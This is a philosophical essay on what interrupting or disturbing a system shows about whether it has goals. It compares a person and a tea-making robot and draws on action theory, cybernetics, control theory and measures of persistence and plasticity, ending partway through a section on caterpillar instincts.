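# What Interrupting an Agent Shows About Its Agency

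## What does it mean to interrupt an agent?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in general terms, as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. This definition leaves open which beings qualify. People do, but philosophers disagree about animals, bacteria and machines. Computing also uses "agent" for programs that carry out tasks with some independence, but *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) points out that this technical term implies nothing about agency in the philosophical sense. One way to investigate the disagreement is to interrupt a possible agent partway through what it is doing and see what happens to its goal.

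Maya is making tea. She has boiled the kettle and put a teabag in a cup, and she is about to pour when the phone rings in the next room. Across the hall, a kitchen robot is making tea by the same steps. It is also about to pour when somebody unplugs it.

As a working definition, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals, though what else agency requires is disputed. A goal is an outcome towards which a system directs its behaviour, whether or not the system is aware of it. Here the goal is a cup of tea. A mechanism is a set of organised parts whose activities together produce a behaviour. In the robot, these parts are motors, sensors and a processor; in Maya, they are muscles and a nervous system. A system's state is the stored information that, together with its inputs, determines what it does next. The robot's state includes a record that the bag is in the cup and the water is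 not, and Maya's includes her memory of having got that far.

An interruption is an outside event that stops or alters the mechanism producing a behaviour while the behaviour is under way. Pulling the plug is one example, and the phone call is a milder one, since it leaves Maya's brain in working order but turns it to another task. A disturbance is a change in the surroundings that pushes a system off course but leaves its mechanism intact. If somebody slides the cup along the counter, Maya reaches further, and so does a well-made robot. This tendency to get back on course is called persistence. The distinction between interruption and disturbance is not perfectly sharp, because a ringing phone is also a change in the surroundings and counts as an interruption only because of its effect on the tea-making. Self-interruption, as when Maya remembers that there is no milk and puts the kettle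 down unprompted, raises separate questions.

### Four things that can happen to the goal

Suppose the call ends after two minutes, just as the robot's power returns. In the mildest case, the interruption has only paused the goal. Maya comes back and pours the water, and so does the robot, whose memory survived the power cut. Both continue from where they stopped, so information about how far they had got must have been preserved. That information may be outside the agent. For example, Maya may have forgotten how far she had got and worked it out from the dry teabag in the cup.

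A reset, by contrast, puts the system back in an earlier state, with no record of what it has done or intended since. A robot that loses its step count in the power cut starts again from the first step, boils the kettle again and adds a second tea bag to the first. Maya might do the same if she fainted and came round wanting tea but remembering nothing of the last five minutes. The effect depends on how far back the reset goes. If the robot returns to its state just after somebody ordered tea, it loses its progress but keeps the goal. If it returns to its state before the order, it loses the goal too and stands idle until somebody asks again.

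Sometimes another goal replaces the old one, as when the caller tells Maya that her father is in hospital and she leaves at once, or when the robot restarts with an instruction to wash the dishes. Sometimes the goal is lost for good and nothing replaces it. Maya hangs up, goes back to her desk and never returns to the tea, or the power cut destroys the robot's record of the order. If Maya makes tea at five o'clock because she is thirsty again, she has a new goal with the same content as the old one.

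These cases can look exactly alike during the interruption, because nobody is pouring anything in any of them. An observer who knows only that the behaviour has stopped therefore cannot tell whether the agent still has the goal.

In ordinary speech, we can say that someone is doing something even while she takes a break from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes someone writing a letter who takes a break, cooks a snack and goes to the bathroom. She is still writing a letter, because she represents herself as doing so and that representation guides what she does. The philosopher Falvey called this the "openness of the progressive". Jennifer Hornsby's *Basic Activity* considers interruptions that turn out to be final. In her example, Ann sets out to run a mile but stops when she twists her ankle. There was never an action of running a mile, but Ann was engaged in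 running one until she stopped. Similarly, if an interruption keeps Maya from ever finishing making tea, it remains true that she was making it.

Stopping an agent's behaviour also doesn't stop it from being an agent. Luca Ferrero notes in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency* (2022) that agency is a capacity, and people keep it while they are temporarily unconscious and not exercising it. So when Maya faints, she stops pouring but is still an agent. How fainting affects her plan for tea is a separate question.

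### Two opposed arguments

People nevertheless draw conclusions about agency from interruptions, and they draw them in both directions. The mechanism argument goes from the stop to the absence of a goal:

1. When somebody interrupts the mechanism behind a thing's behaviour, its pursuit of an outcome stops or starts over.
2. If interrupting a mechanism is enough to stop or restart a pursuit, the pursuit is nothing more than the running of that mechanism.
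3. A thing whose pursuit is nothing more than the running of a mechanism has no goals of its own.
4. Therefore the thing has only a mechanism, and no goals of its own.

Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* gives a blunt version of premise 3. The robot fires a laser at whatever appears blue. Alexander argues that it is executing its program, not minimising anything, and that any goal is someone's interpretation. A commenter in the forum discussion *What is an agent in reductionist materialism?* comes closer to the topic of interruption. The commenter distinguishes processors, such as circuits that compute only when something excites them and then go quiet, from agents, which keep changing their pattern of activity even when nothing in the environment acts on them.

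The resumption argument goes the other way:

1. After an interruption, the thing takes up the same goal again.
2. It could do so only if something in it kept the goal while the behaviour had stopped.
3. Whatever keeps a goal through a stop in this way has that goal.
4. Therefore the thing has a goal.

The intuition, according to another commenter in the same discussion, is that a system is goal-driven if, in different circumstances, it would have behaved differently to reach the same goal, for instance by going round an obstacle. Ferrero makes a similar but weaker claim, that pursuing a goal seems to *require* some minimal persistence in the face of interference. That makes persistence necessary for having a goal, whereas the resumption argument needs it to be sufficient. Obstacles also differ from interruptions, because a robot's mechanism keeps working while it steers round a chair but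 stops when someone unplugs it.

The two arguments cannot both be sound, because their conclusions contradict each other. An agent has to stop before it can resume, so premise 1 of each argument is true whenever Maya or the robot stops and then resumes. At least one of the other premises must therefore be false. Which one depends a good deal on what an agent is.

### The standard account: intentional action

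Much of the philosophy of action since the 1960s has started from intentional action. On the standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, a being is an agent if it can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. The standard theory adds that a movement is an intentional action when the right mental states cause it in the right way.

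For Davidson, the right states were a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Maya wants tea, and she believes that pouring boiling water on a teabag will get her some. Davidson held that these states are causes because a person can have several desires that would make sense of what she does, only one of which explains it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action, Larry goes to the barber for a haircut, but he may also have wanted a cream soda and believed that the barber sold it. On Davidson's view, the haircut was his reason because the desire for a haircut, not the desire for a cream soda, caused him to go.

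Michael Bratman later argued that desires and beliefs are not enough. Someone may want clean teeth and know that dentists clean them, but still not set off until she intends to go. Intentions settle what to do and let people plan around that decision, but only if they are stable, meaning that they resist reconsideration. Stability is the part of the theory that matters most for interruption. If Maya's goal is an intention of Bratman's kind, one would expect it to outlast a phone call, because she couldn't plan around an intention she gave up whenever the phone rang.

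The phrase "in the right way" has been hard to define. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he doesn't let go intentionally. Harry Frankfurt responded by looking at what guides a movement while it is happening, rather than at what came before it. On his view, if an interruption cuts off the guidance halfway through a movement, the rest of the movement merely happens.

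Philosophers disagree about who has the mental states that the standard theory requires for agency. Davidson thought that only language users have them. Others ascribe beliefs and desires to animals wherever this best explains their behaviour. Daniel Dennett's test is whether ascribing such states successfully predicts behaviour, and on that test there is no obvious obstacle to saying that the tea robot wants to make tea. But most defenders of the standard theory are realists, who require an agent to have the right internal states with the right contents, and it is far from obvious that the robot has any.

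### The broader account: organisms and machines

The standard theory looks too demanding for simple creatures. Elisabeth Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, makes the general point that starting from intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency. The broader account does not require beliefs and intentions, and counts as an agent any system that itself directs its behaviour towards a goal. It has two versions, which differ on whether robots are agents.

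One version ties agency to self-maintenance. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by producing its own membrane.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the active source of what goes on between it and its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** it regulates that activity by a norm that its own organisation generates.

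A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. A Parkinson's tremor does not count as agency, because the movement is not subject to any of the person's norms. A kitten being warmed by its mother does not meet the asymmetry condition, because the mother is doing the warming.

The asymmetry condition can be written mathematically. Let S be the state of the agent and E the state of its environment. Then dS/dt = F_Q(S, E) and dE/dt = G_Q(S, E), where Q is the set of conditions and constraints on the coupling between the two. These equations are symmetrical, since the change in each state depends on both. The asymmetry comes from a third equation, Δp = H_T(S), where p is a part of Q that the agent can alter. For example, a diver at the edge of a cliff alters p with a few muscle movements, and gravity then pulls the diver down. The subscript T restricts this to an interval of time.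 An agent must be capable of modulating the coupling at certain times but need not always be doing so, so a system can be inactive for a while and still be an agent.

Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things in principle, but ordinary robots do not qualify because a designer or observer has to define them as units and set what counts as success for them. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) later traces the same idea from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

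The other version concerns what a system can do, and machines fare much better under it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva looking for a place to anchor on a reef and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room both rank low on this profile, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that they are agents to some degree. Philip Pettit similarly describes a robot that sets fallen bottles upright. It has to register each bottle's size, shape, distance and direction and adjust what it does accordingly. The tea robot belongs with these examples.

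### Which premises depend on which account

Premise 1 of the mechanism argument is a factual claim that doesn't depend on either account. It is as true of Maya under anaesthetic as of the robot without power, so if the other premises held for mechanisms in general, she would have no goals either. Neither account supports premise 2, which is a claim about what one can learn about a whole by stopping its parts.

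Whether premise 3 is true depends on the account of agency. On the standard theory it is false as a general claim, because that theory explains agency by a being's functional organisation, in which mental states cause movements. The premise could still hold for the robot if its particular mechanism contained no beliefs, desires or intentions, but pulling out the plug does not show that. The premise has better support among philosophers who think that action needs an irreducible power of the agent, or an uncaused act of will. For them, the agent plays no part in a pursuit made up entirely of events in a mechanism. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency, the view that explains action by causal relations between events is by far the most widely accepted.

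Barandiaran and colleagues hold a position in between. They argue that the agent as a whole drives itself, rather than being driven by a local mechanism working in isolation. On this view, a pursuit is the agent's own if it comes from an entire self-maintaining organisation, even though that organisation is also a mechanism, but not if it comes from one detachable module. They would accept the argument's conclusion about the tea robot because its standard of success was always its designer's, which has nothing to do with unplugging. Chai and Railton also observe that humans specify most of the goals of present AI systems, but do not think this rules out agency.

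Premise 3 of the resumption argument is close to true by definition on the capacities version, where having a goal is mostly a matter of storing one that keeps directing behaviour. A realist about intentions will want more than this, because a robot can resume perfectly using a number in memory that records "step four", and it is hard to see why that number must be an intention. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns more generally that outward behaviour can easily mislead about what is happening inside.

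Premise 2 of the resumption argument is doubtful on every account, as the tea example shows. The dry teabag may have shown Maya where she had stopped. The robot's owner may have come back and ordered tea again. Maya may have lost the goal, seen the kettle and formed the same intention again. The standard theory can at least describe that last possibility, because on that theory an old intention that survives and a new one that replaces it are different states with different causes. A record of which outcomes a system tends towards is not enough to distinguish the two. That requires finding out what the system stored while it was stopped.

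## Does returning to a goal after a disturbance show that a system has one?

Disturbances are easier to interpret than interruptions because the mechanism keeps running and an observer can watch what it does. If somebody slides Maya's cup along the counter, the observer only has to see whether the water still ends up in it. Many philosophers and scientists have treated this kind of correction as the mark of a goal. If they are right, that would help the resumption argument, since resuming a task after a phone call looks like a more drastic correction of the same kind.

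### From Romeo to the torpedo

In 1890 the psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never travel round its edge. Romeo also goes straight to Juliet when nothing is in the way, but when he meets a wall he climbs it. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog rising through water beneath an upturned jar. The bubbles lodge under the glass, while the frog swims back down and escapes round the rim. The filings and bubbles follow a fixed path that reaches the end only by accident, while Romeo and the frog can vary their path to reach the same end. James took this choice of means to a future end as his criterion for the presence of a mind.

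He also described experiments that altered the animal instead of its surroundings. If a physiologist puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is then amputated, the frog will often use the left one. Pflüger and Lewes inferred that the wiping had a purpose, since a simple trigger for the right leg would not have moved the left. James did not commit himself to this inference, which is open to doubt because the frog's spinal cord might contain a second reflex that the acid sets off when the first fails to remove it. The wiping would then still be mechanical.

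James thought that a future end could shape present behaviour because the agent has an idea of it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed a mechanism that needs no ideas. They counted behaviour as purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies, but a clock doesn't, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its movement has no final condition.

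On their account, purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback: the gap between an object's position and its goal controls what the object does next, so that the gap shrinks. When a torpedo that homes on sound veers to the left of a ship, the sound reaches it from the right, and this difference turns the rudder to the right. Negative feedback was one of the founding ideas of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and it applied to both in the same terms.

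Feedback can also go wrong. When a patient with disease of the cerebellum tries to bring a glass of water to their mouth, the hand swings in larger and larger arcs as it gets closer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to a machine that overshoots with every correction. The patient plainly has the goal of drinking, so failing to get back on course is poor evidence that a system has no goal. The result of a disturbance also depends on when it happens. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for signals from its eyes to alter the movement once it has begun. The snake can therefore adjust if the frog jumps aside just before the strike, but not if the frog jumps during it.

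In an early reply, *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) observed that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation". In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, so a stone at the foot of a hill is correlated with the hill. The 1943 paper's notion of feedback does more to exclude the stone than its definition of purpose does.

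### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers in the following decades tried to say more exactly what all goal-directed behaviour has in common. Gerd Sommerhoff required that a system flexibly modify its behaviour to reach its target. R. B. Braithwaite emphasised plasticity, the tendency to reach the same goal from different starting points or by different routes. Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence and traced both to how a system's parts respond to one another. His standard example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. When it rises, the kidneys remove more water, and when it falls, the muscles release more.

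These accounts treat goal-directedness as something a system either has or lacks. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, made it a matter of degree and devised a measure for each property. Persistence is

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R),

where N is the total number of moves a system makes, G is the number that take it closer to the goal, and R is the proportion that would do so by chance. The numerator is how far the system beats chance, and the denominator is the most by which anything could beat it. A system that moves at random scores 0, and one that never takes a wrong step scores 1. Suppose that 70 of a robot's 100 moves bring it closer to the kettle, in an open space where half of all random moves would do so. Then P = (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. If the walls of the kitchen raised the chance rate to 0.6, the same 70 moves would give only 0.25. Where the walls leave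 no way to go except towards the kettle, R is 1 and the measure is undefined.

Plasticity is Q = 1/S, where S is the slope of the best-fitting line on a plot of a system's path length against its starting distance from the goal. A system that always goes straight to the goal travels one more metre for each extra metre of starting distance, so S and Q are both 1. If each extra metre adds two metres of path, S is 2 and Q is 0.5.

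The two measures can give different results. Someone who edges towards a goal in tiny zigzags makes mostly good moves and has high persistence, but her path is very long. Someone else may drift at random most of the time but make a few long moves straight towards the goal.

Lee and McShea applied the measures to bacteria and to a person. The *E. coli* swam in a narrow channel where an attractive chemical grew more concentrated towards one end. These bacteria cannot steer, so they swim straight for a while, tumble into a random new direction and swim again. Their straight runs last longer when the concentration is rising. Along most of the channel their persistence was about 0.04. In one typical stretch, about 52% of their half-second moves (13,748 of 26,303) went towards the higher concentration. Their plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where Lee and McShea drew the finishing line.

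The person had to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along the lines of a grid, and did so 40 times. Persistence varied with distance from the source. Between three and four grid units away, where the finger could usually feel the heat, 85 of 120 moves were good and P was 0.48. Further out, P was generally lower. It was still above chance, partly because the person could see the plate and tended to avoid its edges in favour of unexplored areas. Plasticity was only about 0.18. The two tasks had almost nothing in common, so the results don't show that bacteria are more plastic than people, and Lee and McShea don't claim that they are.

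They also warn that the measures do not decide which systems are goal-directed, since there is no score above which a system counts as having a goal. An observer has to know where the goal is before counting any moves towards it, so an observer cannot use the measures to discover the goal. The measures also assume that the system's mechanism stays the same throughout. If someone unplugs a robot halfway to the kettle, it has no meaningful score for the whole trip, which limits what we can learn about interruption from persistence in this sense.

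### What is the driver controlling?

Control theory offers a way to find a goal that the observer does not already know. Powers (1978) argued in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* that control systems control what they sense, varying their actions as needed to keep it steady. An observer who records only the actions will therefore miss their purpose. For example, a driver in a gusty crosswind turns the wheel left and right in no obvious pattern, while the car stays in its lane.

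Let x be the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and let w be the distance the wind alone would have pushed it. The driver has a preferred position r, which Powers calls a reference signal, and steers against any departure from it with strength K. Powers's equations allow for any relationship between these quantities, but in the simplest case steering moves the car by K(r − x). The car's position is the sum of what the steering and the wind do:

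x = K(r − x) + w, so x = (Kr + w)/(1 + K).

Suppose the driver wants the middle of the lane, so r = 0, and K = 19. A gust that would have pushed the car 100 cm sideways moves it only 5 cm, because steering has moved it 95 cm the other way. If the driver wants to be 30 cm to the left, the car will settle close to that position, whichever way the wind blows. An observer can't see r but can infer it from where the car keeps ending up.

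The test for a controlled variable uses the difference between the 100 cm and the 5 cm:

1. Guess which variable the system is controlling.
2. Work out how far a disturbance would move that variable if the system did nothing.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure how far the variable actually moves.
4. If it moves as far as predicted, reject the guess. If it moves much less, check that the system can sense the variable and that its own actions cancelled the disturbance.

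When a system corrects for a disturbance, the correction may fit several guesses about its goal. The driver could be keeping a fixed distance from the painted lines or from the kerb, since the wind pushes the car away from both. But if road workers repaint the lines half a metre to the right and the car follows them, the driver was not keeping a fixed distance from the kerb. Samir Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) reports a biological case. Some freshwater plankton change their depth during the day. The philosopher Larry Wright pointed out that experiments with artificial light can show that they are keeping the light around them constant, even if something else that normally varies with light is what helps them survive. Wright thought it was the oxygen supply, and Okasha thinks it is more likely the avoidance of predators. In either case, the experiments show what the plankton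 respond to without showing how the response helps them.

Actual driving is more complicated than the equation. In a simulator experiment by Wolters, van der El and colleagues, twelve people followed a winding road at a fixed speed, so the place where the car should be kept changing while wind gusts pushed the car sideways. A driver may also be content with any position between the lines, and will then resist a gust only a little in the middle of the lane but resist the same gust strongly near the edge. Someone who tested only the middle would wrongly conclude that the driver did not care about staying in the lane.

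A car with automatic lane-keeping passes the same test as a human driver. Powers would say that the difference is where the reference signal comes from. He points out that the "input" arriving from outside in Norbert Wiener's well-known diagram of a control system is the reference signal, though many readers took it for a stimulus. He says it comes from outside only because engineers build machines for other people to set. In an organism, internal processes set the reference signal, and Powers says that another name for it is purpose. Experimenters can miss this when they judge a volunteer by their own purposes. If they tell her to keep a cursor on a mark and she prefers to hold it a little to one side, they record an error, although she may be controlling its position perfectly.

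This is a real difference between Maya and a lane-keeping system, but resistance to wind does not reveal it. An observer can use the test to find what value the system is maintaining, but finding who or what chose that value requires looking at how it was set. Even then, the distinction between values set inside the system and values set outside it is not very clean, because a passenger can also change a driver's reference signal by asking her to keep left.

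### The marble in the bowl

If persistence and plasticity were enough for having a goal, a marble in a bowl would have one. When pushed up the side, it returns to the bottom from any direction and any height. In a bowl filled with treacle, the marble sinks back without overshooting, always moving towards the bottom by the shortest path. It then scores 1 on the measures of both persistence and plasticity, far above the bacteria and the person with a finger on the hot plate.

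Nagel refused to accept that the marble has a goal, because then nearly every process that settles into an equilibrium would have one and the word "goal" would no longer distinguish anything. Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the marble on the grounds that its behaviour is passive, since the push supplies the energy for its return. That argument would not exclude a pendulum whose steel bob swings over a powered electromagnet.

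Nagel's own answer was that a goal-directed system must have variables that are independent of one another, so that within limits any value of one is compatible with any value of the others. He called this orthogonality. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Mark Bedau considers several ways to make this idea precise and argues that each either includes something without a goal or excludes something with one.

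| Condition added to persistence and plasticity | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes the band's length |
| At least two independent forces restore the system | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes |
| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the water in the blood |
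| Disturbing forces are independent of restoring forces | Most genuine goal-directed systems fail, because their corrections match the disturbances |
| The system's own structure makes the correction match the disturbance | The marble and bowl pass |
| The link between disturbance and correction is not simple and direct | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum passes |

The fifth condition bears most closely on interruption. Nagel illustrated it with the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that keep the engine at a steady speed. With the governor disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the balance between them depended on how the machine was built and not on laws of nature alone. Bedau answers that the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl also depends on the structure of a system, because the marble no longer returns if the bowl is smashed.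 Taking the system apart gives the same result in both cases, although only the engine with its governor is supposed to have a goal.

The controlled-variable test gives a better answer. When we predict how far a gust will move the car, we assume the steering wheel stays still. When we predict how far a push will move the marble, we include the slope and gravity, so the marble moves exactly as far as predicted and fails the test. This result depends on treating the slope as part of the marble's surroundings. The marble can pass if we instead treat the marble and the bowl as one system and the slope's pull as that system's action.

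Bedau thinks that adding complexity will never solve the problem, because the marble's return to the bottom has no value to anyone. Suppose instead that an animal's organ of balance were a marble-like object in a bowl-like cavity. The object would move exactly as the marble does, but it would be part of a goal-directed system because keeping it at the bottom would be good for the animal. This resembles the view of Barandiaran and colleagues that an agent must have norms of its own, but Bedau's condition is easier for machines to meet. A steam engine's governor qualifies because it benefits the people who use the engine.

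The example is persuasive about organs but less so about what a system is trying to do, since people pursue plenty of things that do no good to them or anyone else. A smoker searching the house for cigarettes at midnight clearly has a goal. Bedau could reply that the capacity for such searches is usually good for the smoker, but then the value belongs to the capacity, and we can't use it to work out what she is looking for tonight.

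### Goals that are missing or impossible

The marble example suggests that persistence and plasticity are not sufficient for having a goal. Other cases suggest that the feedback account leaves out goals that people have. Israel Scheffler objected that people can search for things that do not exist, such as the Holy Grail or the philosopher's stone. Rosenblueth and colleagues required signals from the goal, but a Grail that does not exist cannot send any. No one could calculate the persistence of a knight looking for it either, because no place counts as closer to it. Okasha gives the example of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up.

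Powers has a good reply, because on his account the signals do not have to come from the goal. When Maya searches the cupboard for teabags and there are none left, she compares what she sees on each shelf with what she is looking for, and the mismatch keeps her searching. Both the comparison and the standard she compares the shelves with are in her head, so she can keep searching even though there are no teabags.

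Douglas Ehring objects that a system can have an impossible goal. Nagel required a goal-directed system to be able to adjust itself until it finds a combination of variables that achieves the goal. For centuries people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. That was their goal, even though no combination of steps achieves it. One might instead require only that the system get closer to its goal, as Bedau says defenders of this approach already do for systems that never quite reach theirs. That works when there are degrees of success. But a geometer who wants an exact construction is not satisfied by a good approximation, and may reject one that is closer than any she has drawn before.

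The better reply again appeals to what is inside the system. The geometer counts as wanting to square the circle because something in her represents a squared circle and guides what she draws. Okasha argues more generally that a system's behaviour is compatible with too many goals, so philosophers would do better to define goals by internal factors instead. The most promising candidate is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. If the things we call goal-directed have no such state in common, Okasha thinks we should consider that we are projecting goals onto them.

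Two of Okasha's examples challenge James's contrast. *Portia* spiders make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and seem to survey the ground first. Their behavior resembles Romeo's at the wall, but experiments indicate that they are following a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. Unlike Romeo, humans often give up or want something else when they meet an obstacle. Ferrero may still be right that pursuing a goal requires some minimal persistence, but a person can have a goal for five minutes and drop it at the first difficulty.

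Watching a system's behaviour cannot settle whether it has a goal if we also need to look inside it. Looking inside does not automatically favour people over machines. A lane-keeping system stores a value for the car's position and compares it with what its cameras register, which is close to what Okasha describes. We need a theory of representation to decide whether that value represents a goal or is only a number that engineers find convenient to call one, and we cannot get that theory from observing that the system resists disturbance.

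### Does it depend on how we look?

Whether the marble passes the controlled-variable test depended on whether the bowl was part of the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such choices are unavoidable. They start from the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, but count adapting to what happens as a separate, fourth one. To judge whether a system meets each condition, one must first settle something else:

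- which parts belong to the system;
- which variables to include when tracing the causes of its actions;
- what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal;
- what kind of change in behaviour counts as adapting.

Abel and colleagues call these four choices a reference frame and claim that a system can be an agent in one frame but not in another.

In the driver example, the first choice, what to include in the system, determines whether a gust counts as a disturbance. If the system is the driver and the car, the gust is a disturbance from outside and the steering is a correction. If the system also includes the air around them, the gust is an internal event and nothing has disturbed the system. The last choice, what counts as adapting, also matters. A driver who always turns the wheel by the same amount in response to the same gust is adapting to the wind in one sense, but in another she is following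 a fixed rule and not adapting.

Their argument about goals uses a result from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn to act so as to increase a numerical reward. If an observer tries to work backwards from what a system does to the reward it is pursuing, a reward of zero for every outcome always fits, because then nothing the system does could be a mistake. Less trivially, the observer can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C as having that goal. Experiments rule out many such descriptions. If the lines on the road move and the car follows them, the driver did not have the goal of staying near the kerb. But no number of gusts will rule out the zero reward, since it makes every response to a gust equally good, so the observer needs something other than the behaviour to exclude it.

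Bedau argues against making goals depend on observers. If a system had a goal only when someone took an interest in where it ended up, nothing would have had goals before people existed, and undiscovered organisms would have none today. Caring where a marble comes to rest doesn't give the marble a goal either. These points count against the view that human interest creates goals, but not against the view that goals must be described relative to a frame, because a frame is available whether or not anyone adopts it. Similarly, a train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but the train was moving relative to the track before anyone looked.

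That comparison helps only if there are reasons to prefer some frames to others. Abel and colleagues call the choice arbitrary, but they mention Dennett's test of predictive success as a possible way to make it. They leave comparing such principles, formally defining a frame, and proving their claim to later work. Dennett's test does fairly well on the cases here. If we describe the driver as preferring a certain lane position, we can predict what she will do in winds nobody has recorded. Describing the marble as wanting the bottom of the bowl adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity and the slope. So the frame-dependence of agency weakens the claim that persistence proves agency in every frame, but it doesn't make all frames equally good.

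### Being ready to correct

The tests so far involve corrections that happen, whereas Harry Frankfurt's "The Problem of Action" (1978) concerns corrections that would have happened if needed. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, quotes its central example, a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. She is satisfied with its speed and direction, so she never touches the controls. The car is still under her guidance, because she was prepared to intervene if necessary and was in a position to do so more or less effectively.

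Frankfurt first defines purposive behaviour as behaviour that meets two conditions. It must be subject to adjustments that compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it, and whatever explains the need for an adjustment must not also explain the adjustment. The wind explains why a car drifts, for instance, but one needs to mention the driver to explain why it comes back. The second condition arguably excludes the marble, because the slope and gravity explain both how far up the side a push sends it and why it rolls back down.

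Purposive behaviour is not always action, however. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen to compensate, but she does not widen them. Carter (2023) uses this example in *The Coast is Not Clear* to illustrate Frankfurt's further requirement that the movement must be guided by the agent herself, not merely by some mechanism in her.

Guidance therefore differs from persistence in two ways. It can exist when there are no corrections to measure, and it can end without any change in behaviour. On a calm day and a straight slope, the coasting driver makes no corrections, and her car moves exactly like an empty one with its brakes off. Only a disturbance, or knowledge of her state, would distinguish the two cars. If she faints halfway down, nobody is guiding her car any more, but it rolls on exactly as before.

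The second addition is to ask whether the person guides the correction. The pupil of an eye and the driver of a car may both resist disturbances very reliably, and no measure of persistence would show that the person guides the driving but not the pupil's response.

Alfred Mele gives two counterexamples to the requirement of readiness. In one, a demon who can read the driver's mind would paralyse him if he ever decided to intervene. He never decides to, so the demon does nothing. The driver seems to coast on purpose, just as he would without the demon, yet he was never in a position to intervene. In the other, a reckless driver has resolved to keep coasting whatever happens. He also coasts on purpose, but he is not prepared to intervene.

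Carter replies to the first by rejecting examples of this type, but admits that Frankfurt could not do the same, because Frankfurt introduced them himself in his work on moral responsibility. The literature on abilities that Di Nucci mentions offers another reply, which would require Frankfurt to give up less. Some philosophers treat an ability as a disposition, and something can have a disposition that circumstances would prevent it from showing. For example, a fragile glass is still fragile when it is wrapped in thick padding. In the same way, the driver may still have the ability to steer even though the demon would stop him from using it. Frankfurt would have to drop the words "in a position to", but he could keep the idea that guidance consists in a readiness to correct.

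Carter replies to the second counterexample that being prepared to intervene only means being able to. If the reckless driver came round a bend and saw his family standing across the road, he might well brake, whatever he had resolved. That is true, but being able to intervene is not enough for guidance. A passenger absorbed in a book may be able to reach the wheel easily, but she is not guiding the car. Unlike her, the driver is attending to where the car goes and intends it to go there. So the account seems to need intention after all, although Frankfurt wanted to explain action without relying on what caused it.

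Di Nucci accepts that intentions matter to agency and may even be among its causes. He denies only that being caused by the right mental states makes a movement an action. Frankfurt says that when a person acts, the activity of the compensating mechanism *is* her guidance of what she does. He thus rejects the assumption behind the mechanism argument, that a pursuit cannot be the agent's own if it consists in a mechanism running.

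Frankfurt still has to explain why the mechanism that turns the steering wheel counts as the driver's guidance when the one that widens her pupils does not. Part of the answer may be that she can use the first mechanism for other purposes. If she decides to pull over and answer the phone, she will use the same eyes and hands that kept the car in its lane to steer it out, but her pupils will adjust to the light whatever she decides.

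## What do animals and people do when a task is interrupted?

In the chapter on instinct in the *Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin reports an experiment by the naturalist Pierre Huber on a caterpillar that builds a complicated hammock in stages. When Huber took a caterpillar that had completed the sixth stage and put it into a hammock completed only to the third, it simply repeated the fourth, fifth and sixth stages. When he moved a caterpillar from a hammock at the third stage into one at the sixth, it seemed to have to start from the third stage, where it had left off, and tried to redo the work already done.

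Darwin compared the caterpillar to a person who is interrupted while singing a song or repeating something by rote, and who generally has to go back to recover her train of thought. He wrote that in instincts, as in habits, one action follows another "by a sort of rhythm".

The comparison suggests that the caterpillar has a stored routine, a fixed sequence of actions in which each step leads to the next. A system can run such a routine without storing anything about its usual outcome.

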